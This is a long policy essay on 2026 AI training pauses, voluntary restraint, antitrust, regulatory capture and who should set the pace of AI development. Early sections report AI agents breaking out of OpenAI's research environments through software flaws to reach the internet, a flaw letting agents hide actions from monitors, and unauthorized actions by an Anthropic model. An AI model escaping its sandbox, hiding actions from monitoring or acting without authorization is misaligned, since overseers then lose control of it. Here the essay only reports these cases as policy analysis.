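| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks | To secure its research environments and monitor more of them |
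| Anthropic, August | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment; no incident |

OpenAI's August pause was only partial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes it as a temporary slowing of "the pace of scaling". The company kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer but continued smaller runs, other research and product work, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. Anthropic then became the second leading lab to disclose a pause, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training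 following rogue agent hacks* (2026). One of Anthropic's incidents involved unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5.

The September pause went further and found more. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its own research environments, and some succeeded. According to the company's account in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, but OpenAI found no easy way for them to do this while hidden from its monitors. It fixed what it found and resumed training on 1 October. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web uses, so outsiders benefited too.

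This is good evidence that a short voluntary pause can accomplish something. A legislature could not have acted within days, and an inspector might not have known where to look. It is weaker evidence that outsiders could tell whether the work was finished. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had restarted three weeks earlier. The day before, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described other weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

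OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. Each followed a visible failure and ended when the company decided it had fixed that failure. Regulators would welcome this in any industry, but it is much closer to a factory closing a line to repair a machine than to the slowdown that the companies' leaders were calling for by then.

### Shared promises, from July to November

Employees of AI labs called for a slower pace before their executives did. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts a July appeal by 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs among the forerunners of the later proposals. In his September essay, "Pacing the Frontier", Amodei links his plan to an industry letter of the same name.

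In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now learn about alignment from models that actually deceive and cheat.

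His plan had three steps, each needing more cooperation than the last. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as banks do with some of their supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally their governments would seek agreement with China. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI soon did the same.

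In terms of the race game, this was the right place to start, because evaluators shorten the time a company can cheat unnoticed. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that neither lab has quite delivered employee-like access. He doesn't accuse them of bad faith. Even a company with no misconduct to hide has trade secrets, and letting outsiders see them is expensive and annoying.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, signed by Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The firms risked little by signing, since nobody can enforce the accord. Huamani reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had already rejected a coordinated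 slowdown, with Huang saying that market forces were enough and that "we don't need any new laws". Their companies could sign because the accord dealt with how firms supervise themselves and not with how fast they develop AI, and a voluntary agreement that includes a whole industry is usually limited to what its least willing member will accept.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced several other measures along with its six-week delay, and together they are the most demanding voluntary package so far. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, lists the others:

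- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security staff may use it at once.

- It will hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, after dozens who had moved already.

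Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments. The 14-day wait is between about a sixth and a quarter as long as the 60 to 90 days he wants Congress to require. Some of the difference may be caution about an untried rule, but much of it is probably due to the disadvantage of going first. A 90-day wait would barely change Anthropic's position relative to OpenAI and Google if they waited too, but waiting 90 days alone could use up its whole lead, since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If that explains the difference, it roughly measures how much safety is lost to competition, as estimated by a participant who wants to be careful.

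Altman and Brockman's call for limits on superintelligence, published the same day, asked labs to agree on the limits and a developer to prove its safeguards before passing each one. As Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Without these details, a company that slows down cannot know when a rival has cheated and can respond only by speeding up. OpenAI's one helpful offer was to keep publishing its models' perplexity scores despite their commercial sensitivity.

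### What rivals released meanwhile

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that "the direction is correct". Google then released Gemini models faster than before. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counts Neon, which came out on 18 November, as the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* advertises "frontier-level intelligence" and third place on a widely used index of AI capability. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon* reports that the model beats Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on nearly every benchmark.

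Google had not promised to stop releasing models, so it would be unfair to call this cheating. It limits Argon, the most powerful of the four, and a cybersecurity version of Neon to selected organizations. Neon mainly improves speed and cost, and Artificial Analysis, which compiles the index, considers it only slightly better than Carbon, an earlier model in the family. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had also been releasing models that autumn, including updates to Mythos and Fable. Still, Google's four releases show that an executive can endorse a slowdown without changing anything that a customer or competitor would notice.

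METR has better evidence about the pace of development. Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff, and a few weeks before the November essay they estimated that its models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that they thought much of the increase came from the help of AI. Anthropic, the most safety-minded of the large labs, was therefore speeding up during the year when its chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down, though nobody knows how fast it would have moved without its pauses.

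### The case for leaving it to the companies

Amodei defends voluntary action with what he calls the Race to the Top, in which companies compete to be responsible. He says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few such messages those companies become "much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. In the race game, this amounts to a claim that the reputational penalty for speeding up can grow large enough to make slowing down the better choice.

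The record supports part of this claim. After Anthropic published a scaling policy, its rivals wrote their own, and OpenAI agreed to embedded evaluators within days. Investors have also punished caution less than one might expect. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the six-week delay, less than two weeks after the company went public. The shares may have risen for other reasons, and investors may have considered six weeks a minor delay, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that shareholders make any delay impossible.

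But rivals have mostly copied paperwork, testing and access, which cost money but don't require a company to give up its lead. Pausing as promised would have required that, and Anthropic dropped its own promise before it had ever stopped a model. Amodei also admits that the Race to the Top works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Zvi objects that rivals then copy both the safety practices and the speed, which is a bad bargain for anyone who thinks even the best current practices are inadequate.

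Voluntary restraint has advantages that do not depend on Amodei's theory. A company can stop within hours of an incident, limit the halt to the work that caused it and restart when engineers have fixed the fault. A statute is slower and more likely to forbid the wrong thing. Voluntary restraint also avoids giving officials a power to halt training that they could later use against a company the president dislikes. Musk adds that government staff may not understand a frontier model well enough to judge it, whereas competitors given a week or two to examine one would find its faults and have a strong incentive to report them.

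These are strong arguments for keeping voluntary pauses, and a sensible law would leave room for them, but they do less to show that such pauses are enough. The flexibility that let OpenAI stop quickly in September also let it decide by itself when to restart. Musk's idea comes closest to solving this problem, since rival labs have both the knowledge to inspect one another and a motive to do so. But rivals might exaggerate one another's faults or quietly agree to overlook them, and no lab has to take part.

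Even Amodei, the leading advocate of the Race to the Top, writes that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". Most people who still say that companies can manage alone, such as Zuckerberg and Huang, doubt that the industry needs to slow down at all. If they are right about the danger, voluntary restraint is enough because very little restraint is needed.

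### How antitrust law gets in the way

Companies that want to escape the race could sign a contract to slow down together, but in most industries that would be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output regardless of whether they did any good. A pact to delay better products looks much like a limit on output. Offenders risk criminal charges, and customers can sue for three times their losses. The four consumers who sued the labs in September allege such a pact.

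Safety is a poor defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding on price would lead to dangerous buildings, so their association was right to forbid it. The Supreme Court replied that Congress had already chosen competition, and that anyone who thought it too dangerous in a particular trade should tell Congress. A court would probably give the same answer to labs that claimed competition in AI was too dangerous.

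Regulators have good reason to distrust pacts to slow technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a similar agreement about cleaning diesel exhaust. Both groups of firms were avoiding competition that would have benefited the public. An AI pact might prevent competition that would harm the public, but its members would claim this whether or not it was true.

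Antitrust law is especially awkward for voluntary restraint because investigators who suspect a cartel look for the same features that make cooperation last. In the race game, companies keep slowing down if they can watch one another and retaliate against cheats. A lab that told its rivals when it planned to train its next model, so that they could match the delay, would give investigators evidence against it.

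Antitrust law still allows a company to slow down on its own and announce it, and a rival to decide independently to do the same. That is one reason the restraints of 2026 were announced separately. Labs can also report to an outside evaluator, who checks each one without passing its plans to the others, and they can work on safety standards through an open standards body, as long as they don't use it to divide the market. Competitors may also lobby together for a law that restricts them all, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act doesn't apply to joint petitions to the government.

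Congress or the president could remove more of the antitrust obstacle. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits. Amodei concedes in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. An opponent of state power might reasonably prefer such an exemption to a forced halt, since it compels nobody. But it would also let a few rich companies legally agree on how quickly their customers get better products, so the government would have to supervise the agreement, and voluntary restraint would no longer be free of state involvement.

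### Signs that restraint is working or failing

A legislator who would rather not coerce anyone can set tests for voluntary restraint in advance and wait for the results. Useful tests measure what companies do when caution hurts their business.

| What to watch | Restraint is working if | It is failing if | Up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of development | Outside evaluators find that the labs have slowed | They find that the labs keep accelerating | METR found Anthropic moving twice as fast as a year earlier |
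| End of a pause | Outsiders confirm the repairs before work restarts | The company alone decides and tells the public later | OpenAI disclosed its October restart after three weeks |
| Promises | They get stricter as models get more capable | The company relaxes them as the limit approaches | Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, then added a 14-day wait |
| Rivals | They match a costly delay within weeks | They use the delay to catch up | OpenAI matched the evaluators; nobody has yet matched the six weeks |
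| Access for evaluators | They see training as it happens and publish freely | The labs limit what they see or may report | Real access, but less than an employee's |
| Incidents | Escapes become rarer and less serious | They recur after the company has fixed the last fault | OpenAI had another escape within weeks of its August pause |

Some of these results are only a few weeks old, and a rival that meant to match Anthropic's delay might not have announced it yet. January, when the delay is due to end, will be a better test. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then. If a competitor releases a much stronger model over the winter and Anthropic still waits because its security work is unfinished, the optimists will have their first clear case of a lab accepting a competitive loss without an accident forcing it to. If Anthropic ends the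 delay on schedule, outsiders will need METR or another evaluator to confirm whether the work was done.

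## Who should decide: companies, experts, voters or legislatures

In January, Anthropic's executives will decide whether to extend their delay or start training, and nobody outside the company can overrule them. Even if they decide wisely, people can still ask what gave them the right to decide, just as a patient may object to a successful operation that the surgeon performed without permission. Companies, scientific experts, voters and legislatures each have some claim to decide how fast AI develops.

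### Companies and the people they answer to

The companies' best argument for deciding is that they know the most about AI. Their engineers see how a model behaves months before anyone else, and in September OpenAI's staff found holes in their research environments that an inspector might well have missed. But Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) points out that the companies also have a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI.

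The directors of AI companies answer mainly to shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Under Delaware law, though, only shareholders can sue directors who fail to do so. Someone who owns no shares and thinks a training run endangers her can't sue the board for neglecting that purpose.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said for years that his company should not have the last word. In 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, he said that it wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* later quoted this remark against the company's plans to restructure. In a 2023 essay, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for the limits and goals of powerful systems to be set democratically, The Decoder reported. In August 2026 he said he feared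 that a handful of companies or people could control AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). On 30 November he wrote that "society will have to decide" how far AI may surpass human intelligence, NDTV Profit reports.

Altman says this decision belongs to everyone, but he did not say how society would make it. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) notes that the essay published with his post does not mention a role for government. Until somebody creates a procedure, OpenAI will keep making the decision itself.

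In *Who Should Pace the Frontier? Not Dario Amodei*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere but should not be trusted to set the pace of frontier AI development. He observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public, and that all of Amodei's proposals favor Anthropic, which already does the testing it wants the government to require of its rivals. Karpf is especially doubtful about outside evaluators with desks inside the labs. Banks put up with resident supervisors because the law requires them to. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and expects that evaluators paid a fifth of that would soon apply for one. Evaluators paid the same would depend on the same funders as the company. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books.

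A law would give evaluators a power that the company could not withdraw, which is Karpf's main point and a good one. It would not remove the pay gap, since bank supervisors also earn less than bankers and sometimes go to work for banks. Amodei has since asked for such a law, but whether his company should help write it remains an open question.

### Regulatory capture and Anthropic's draft bill

Regulatory capture occurs when regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage. The economist George Stigler gave the standard explanation in 1971. Fair Observer's *The Economist Has Mistaken Incumbents for Markets* summarizes his argument that a producer knows what a licensing rule is worth and can afford a lobbyist, while each consumer loses too little to notice. Industries therefore tend to obtain regulation and run it for their own benefit, even when nobody takes a bribe. Townhall's *Against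 AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks repeated the charge in *Fortune* in August 2026. After Amodei's September essay, he added that the labs wanted to form a cartel and that METR was too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to count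 as independent.

Townhall's columnist argues that requiring federal approval for models above a certain size would bring the compliance costs that Sacks says only giant companies can absorb. The columnist also expects the approving agency's experts to come from nonprofits funded by the same donors who invested in Anthropic. Meta, whose free open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, would find it harder to catch up.

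On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill does little to keep out startups. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind it applies only to companies with very large models and either AI revenue above $500 million a year or AI research budgets above $1 billion.

The draft's weakness is that it would make Anthropic itself hard to stop. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to:

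1. show a foreseeable and imminent risk of either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion;
2. show that the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control;
3. petition a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to the independent evaluators;
4. win even after the judge had considered the harm that the order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

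*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a halt would last 45 days. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

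Bullock, quoted in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, reads the bill more charitably. He calls it "pretty reasonable" and points out that it is weakest on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, the two powers that a president with a grudge against one company could most easily abuse. Anthropic had already been the target of such a grudge. Zvi is much harsher and concludes that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government unable to enforce rules against anyone.

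Some economists think "capture" is the wrong word for AI companies' calls for a slowdown. Alex Tabarrok of George Mason University argued in September that the standard model does not apply, and his colleague Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, agreed. In that model, an industry seeks rules that raise its prices or keep out rivals, and slowing down its own product is an unlikely way to do either. Cowen thinks rivalry explains more. In his view, Amodei, Altman and Musk each sincerely believe the others can't be trusted to reach advanced AI first, so each sees little conflict between self-interest and altruism. He advises people to watch spending on computing power, which kept rising during the talk of a pause. The columnist Timothy Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, also rejects the word, but because he thinks big business has no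 need to capture rules it created.

Cowen's account is in some ways less reassuring than Sacks's, because a company that believes the world depends on its winning will find it hard to accept a rule that lets somebody else win, while one that only wants profit may settle for less. But lawmakers can read Anthropic's draft bill without settling anyone's motives. The bill would do far less than Amodei proposed six weeks later, when he called for an agency that could block even an internal training run. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, explained that some of Amodei's ideas were too new to have become legislative language. The version Anthropic's lobbyists push in 2027 will be better evidence about the company than either text.

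### Who counts as an expert

Independent scientists could provide expertise without having a financial stake in AI companies. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence would give them a veto by requiring a scientific consensus, but it doesn't specify whose agreement would count or who would announce the consensus.

The choice of experts can decide the result. In a study published in April 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts, found mostly through AI conference programs. Of these, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. People who work in AI are self-selected, which may also distort their forecasts, and a panel of people who study AI catastrophes would have the opposite bias.

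When a panel is divided, as experts on AI have been for years, the voting rule can decide the result too. Suppose a law defines consensus as agreement among 80 of a panel's 100 members. If development may proceed only after the panel agrees that it is safe, any 21 members can keep the ban in place. If the government may halt development only after the panel agrees that it is dangerous, any 21 can prevent a halt, and lab employees might easily hold that many seats.

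Letting experts decide also raises the question of who pays them. Tech Trenches' *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects* criticizes Demis Hassabis's proposed testing body for relying on industry funding. The body would consult the labs about the tests they had to pass until it could write its own. Hassabis modeled it on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. The law professor Andrew Tuch read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013 and found that it had sanctioned only 18 investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered offering.

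Evaluators find it difficult to be independent even without industry money. METR has said it takes no funding from AI companies, although it uses free computing credits from them. Its critics reply that the few people who understand frontier models mostly know one another, and that the same philanthropists fund many of them. This is true of most young scientific fields, and it supports having several evaluators more than it supports having none.

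The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change certifies a consensus by having hundreds of scientists review the research and governments then approve the summary line by line. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and first published in January 2025, used part of this method. Its 96 contributors, who included nominees of 30 countries, described their disagreements about the risk of losing control of AI and recommended no policy.

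They were probably right to stop there. An expert can estimate the chance that a model will escape, but has no special authority on whether a 1% chance is worth accepting for a new cancer drug. Legislators who ask scientists whether a system is "safe enough" are asking them both how large the risk is and whether it is worth taking.

### What voters have said

The people who would bear the risk have the most obvious claim to judge whether it is worth taking. In polls they clearly favor caution, though what they favor depends on the options the pollster gives them.

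| Pollster and dates | Adults surveyed | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024, published April 2025 | 5,410 | Will the government go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 21% too far, 58% not far enough |
| Gallup, April to May 2025 | 3,128 | Keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% go fast |
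| Future of Life Institute, September to October 2025 | 2,000 | Several policies on superhuman AI | 64% want it never, or not until it is proven safe; 5% want fast, unregulated development |

The 80% in Gallup's poll chose rules over speed, but many of them might oppose a halt. In the same survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who never want superhuman AI with people who would accept it after proof of safety, so we can't tell from it how many support a permanent ban. Gallup did tell respondents that rules could mean slower development, but didn't mention possible effects of the delay, such as a medicine arriving later.

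Smaller differences in wording matter too. After the open letter of March 2023, YouGov found that between 58% and 61% of Americans supported a six-month pause, depending on how it framed the question. The research group Rethink Priorities used more neutral wording that included arguments from both sides, and found 51% in favor and 25% against. Both polls found majority support, but a politician could claim a clear mandate from the first and only a narrow one from the second.

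Elections are harder to dismiss than polls. In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates for governor who promised tougher rules on data centers won in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to Parekh. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that communities also voted on roughly 45 local measures about data centers and passed about 33 restrictive ones. Soon afterwards, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, called for a pause, a federal AI department and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

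The local votes don't support all of that. Landes finds they were mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. A resident who uses a chatbot every day could sensibly vote to put its servers in another county. The measures give legislators a mandate on where companies build and who pays for the power. None of them concerned training a more capable model, so they are weak evidence of what voters think about that.

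### How Cambridge decided in 1976

Pollsters question people before they have had much reason to think about an issue. In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried giving some residents several months to think about one.

Harvard wanted to build a laboratory with P3 containment, the level required for recombinant DNA experiments of moderate risk. Biologists had just replaced the voluntary moratorium of 1974 with safety precautions. But some of Harvard's own scientists, including Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald, opposed the laboratory, partly because the university planned to put it in an old building with a persistent ant infestation. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a parking lot. He spoke of Frankenstein and called a public hearing for 23 June, the day the National Institutes of Health (NIH) released its guidelines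 for the research.

After a second hearing in July, the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to stop the riskier experiments for three months, and later extended the halt. Lower-risk work continued. The city manager then appointed eight residents to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. The chairman, Daniel Hayes, ran a heating-oil business. Other members included a structural engineer, a doctor, a community activist and a nun who worked as a hospital nurse. None of them did recombinant DNA research.

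The board's members met through the autumn, visited laboratories and heard more than 75 hours of testimony. They struggled with the vocabulary at first. When the scientists contradicted one another, the board held a mock trial in which each side could challenge the other and the members acted as the jury.

In January 1977 the board agreed unanimously to let the research go ahead under stricter conditions than the NIH required. The universities would have to put community representatives on their safety committees and monitor whether organisms escaped, and a city committee would oversee the work. The NIH guidelines applied only to scientists it funded, so the board asked the city to apply them to everybody. In February the city council passed an ordinance along these lines that also banned experiments in the highest risk category, P4. The halt had lasted about seven months.

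The board did not claim to know how dangerous the experiments were. It wrote that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify risks to the public "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks", and it asked under what conditions Cambridge would accept them. Many scientists had expected ignorant people to vote for a ban out of fear. Cambridge's rules were stricter than the danger required, and the NIH soon relaxed its own, but the city's rules did not drive the industry away. Biogen moved to Cambridge in 1982, and the city became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology, perhaps partly because companies knew what the rules were.

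A similar panel on AI would face problems that the eight residents did not. Harvard's biologists published their methods and were eager to explain them, while a frontier lab treats its training methods as trade secrets, so a legislature would have to give the panel power to demand disclosure. Five months of hearings is also about as long as it takes to pretrain a frontier model. And Cambridge could stop work only in Cambridge, so a mistake in either direction would have had little effect on the world. Still, the case shows that laypeople can judge a technical dispute when they have time, staff and scientists who argue in front of them.

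### Whether a legislature should wait

A panel can advise, but somebody must turn its advice into law. Legislators can compel testimony, hear from people who disagree and repeal what they got wrong, and voters can remove them. But elected officials also have their own interests. A government that hopes to beat China has a reason to want faster development, and President Trump answered the calls for a slowdown in September with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

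Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who debated Tegmark, thinks legislatures should usually wait for a problem to take shape. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to the people's impulses. He also argues that early rules are hard to undo. Open-weight models, for instance, might be the best protection against a few companies growing too powerful, or they might be a terrible idea. A legislature that restricted them now could cause the concentration of power it feared. Ball says that nobody yet knows whether AI companies will resemble utilities or Standard Oil, and that governments can take only small steps until that becomes clear.

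He has reacted this way himself. He opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, a year later, after new "reasoning models" had impressed him.

American drug law developed the way Ball describes. In 1937 a company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. It was a good law, but legislating after the first accident would be useless if that accident left nobody to legislate or left an AI system that no legislature could control.

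Ball more or less accepts this. He told Wiblin that governments are probably best placed to deal with catastrophic "tail risks", since markets, insurance and liability will not handle very unlikely disasters efficiently. So the disagreement is about what a legislature should react to. It can learn from smaller failures, such as the break-ins of 2026, without waiting for a catastrophe. But Congress has been slow to react even to those. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal AI bill in June and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act in July, and Congress had still not passed it in early December.

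Congress could address both worries by deciding in advance. It could pass a law now that would require a halt only if, for example, evaluators confirmed that a model had escaped its developer's control, and that would expire unless Congress renewed it. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would let its audit requirements and its freeze on the broadest state powers lapse after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. An expiry clause reduces the risk of locking in a bad rule, but a good one could lapse because Congress was busy.

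### States or Congress

The freeze in that draft is an example of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. States have moved faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws, and the federal government has opposed such efforts, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. In 2025, Trump signed an order to curtail state AI laws, but the states carried on.

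Companies and many legislators argue that a model sold in 50 states should not be subject to 50 sets of rules. Opponents usually reply that Congress may override the states' rules and put little in their place. The June draft relied on private audits after training and gave no agency the power to license or veto a model, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed parts of the draft.

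Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would both override the three states' frontier laws but leave alone their laws on matters such as child safety. Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today.

Cimino defended preemption by pointing to nuclear safety, where federal law also displaces state law, though he promised to narrow the draft's wording. The comparison works against him because states gave up nuclear safety to a federal commission that licenses every reactor and can shut one down, whereas Anthropic's draft would move AI safety from the states to a department that could not even set standards for evaluators.

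In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a floor, which states may exceed, rather than a ceiling. A floor lets states add protections if Congress sets weak rules. It also gives considerable power to the strictest large state, because a developer trains one model for the whole country and can't easily train a separate, more restricted one for California. If California prohibited a training run, people in Ohio, who can't vote in California, might never get the model. Such influence over other states may be tolerable for a rule requiring developers to publish test results, but it is a strong reason to have Congress decide whether to halt development.

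### What a majority may not decide

Even a majority of the whole country can't settle some questions by voting, such as whether a system is safe. In 1897 the Indiana House unanimously passed a bill that implied a wrong value for pi. Legislators who overrule a technical finding should have to give their reasons, as the Cambridge board did when it asked for more than the NIH required.

Mill feared majorities as much as kings, and his harm principle limits both. Many people dislike AI because it fills the internet with rubbish or because they resent its owners. Even if 80% of voters felt this way, that would not show that a researcher in a secure laboratory was endangering anyone. To stop the research, a majority would need the same kind of reason as a single official. Some limits on majorities are also legal rights, which courts enforce.

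A majority's authority is also weaker over people who have no vote. About a fifth of Americans are children, and a catastrophe would harm them, later generations and everyone abroad. This is a stronger objection to approving a large risk than to forbidding one, though children would also be worse off if a ban delayed a cure by ten years.

Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and that laws should expire after 19 years so that no generation could bind the next. A ban on superintelligence, however long it was meant to last, would be consistent with that principle as long as later voters could repeal it. A vote to build a system that nobody could switch off would violate the principle, because later voters could not reverse the decision. But a ban could also violate it if the government enforcing the ban kept the only advanced AI for itself and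 used it to stay in power.

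## What constitutions allow

No democracy has yet halted frontier AI training by law, so no court has ruled on whether one may. American judges would have to reason from older cases about encryption software, hydrogen bombs, breweries and raisins. Judging by those cases, Congress could probably stop training runs above a published size. Banning the publication of AI research would be much harder, and an agency relying on old statutes might be able to do very little.

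Congress's basic power to act is the least doubtful of the constitutional questions about a shutdown. Congress may regulate interstate commerce, and in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Supreme Court held that this power let it ban even marijuana that people grew at home for their own use. A data center that serves customers in every state falls more clearly within that power. The serious disputes are about individual rights, mostly free speech.

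### Speech, conduct and the level of scrutiny

How closely a judge examines a law under the First Amendment depends on what the law restricts.

| Test | When courts apply it | What it takes for the law to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law regulates conduct with no special connection to speech | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law limits speech regardless of its content, or limits conduct that is partly expressive | An important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas, and limits not much broader than the aim requires |
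| Strict scrutiny | The law singles out speech for its content | A compelling aim and narrowly tailored limits |
| Prior restraint on national security grounds | The government forbids a publication in advance | Proof that publishing would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage |

Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, also distinguishes laws that restrict a topic from laws that restrict one view of it. A ban on chatbots that discuss elections would restrict a topic, while a ban on chatbots that criticize the president would restrict a view. Courts almost never uphold restrictions on a view.

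Two Supreme Court cases suggest how a judge might decide whether a training run is speech or conduct. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York closed a bookstore because customers used it for prostitution. The Court saw no First Amendment problem, since the state's reason had nothing to do with books. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court struck down a special tax on ink and paper. Although ink isn't speech, the tax singled out the press, and an exemption for small users meant that only a few large newspapers paid it.

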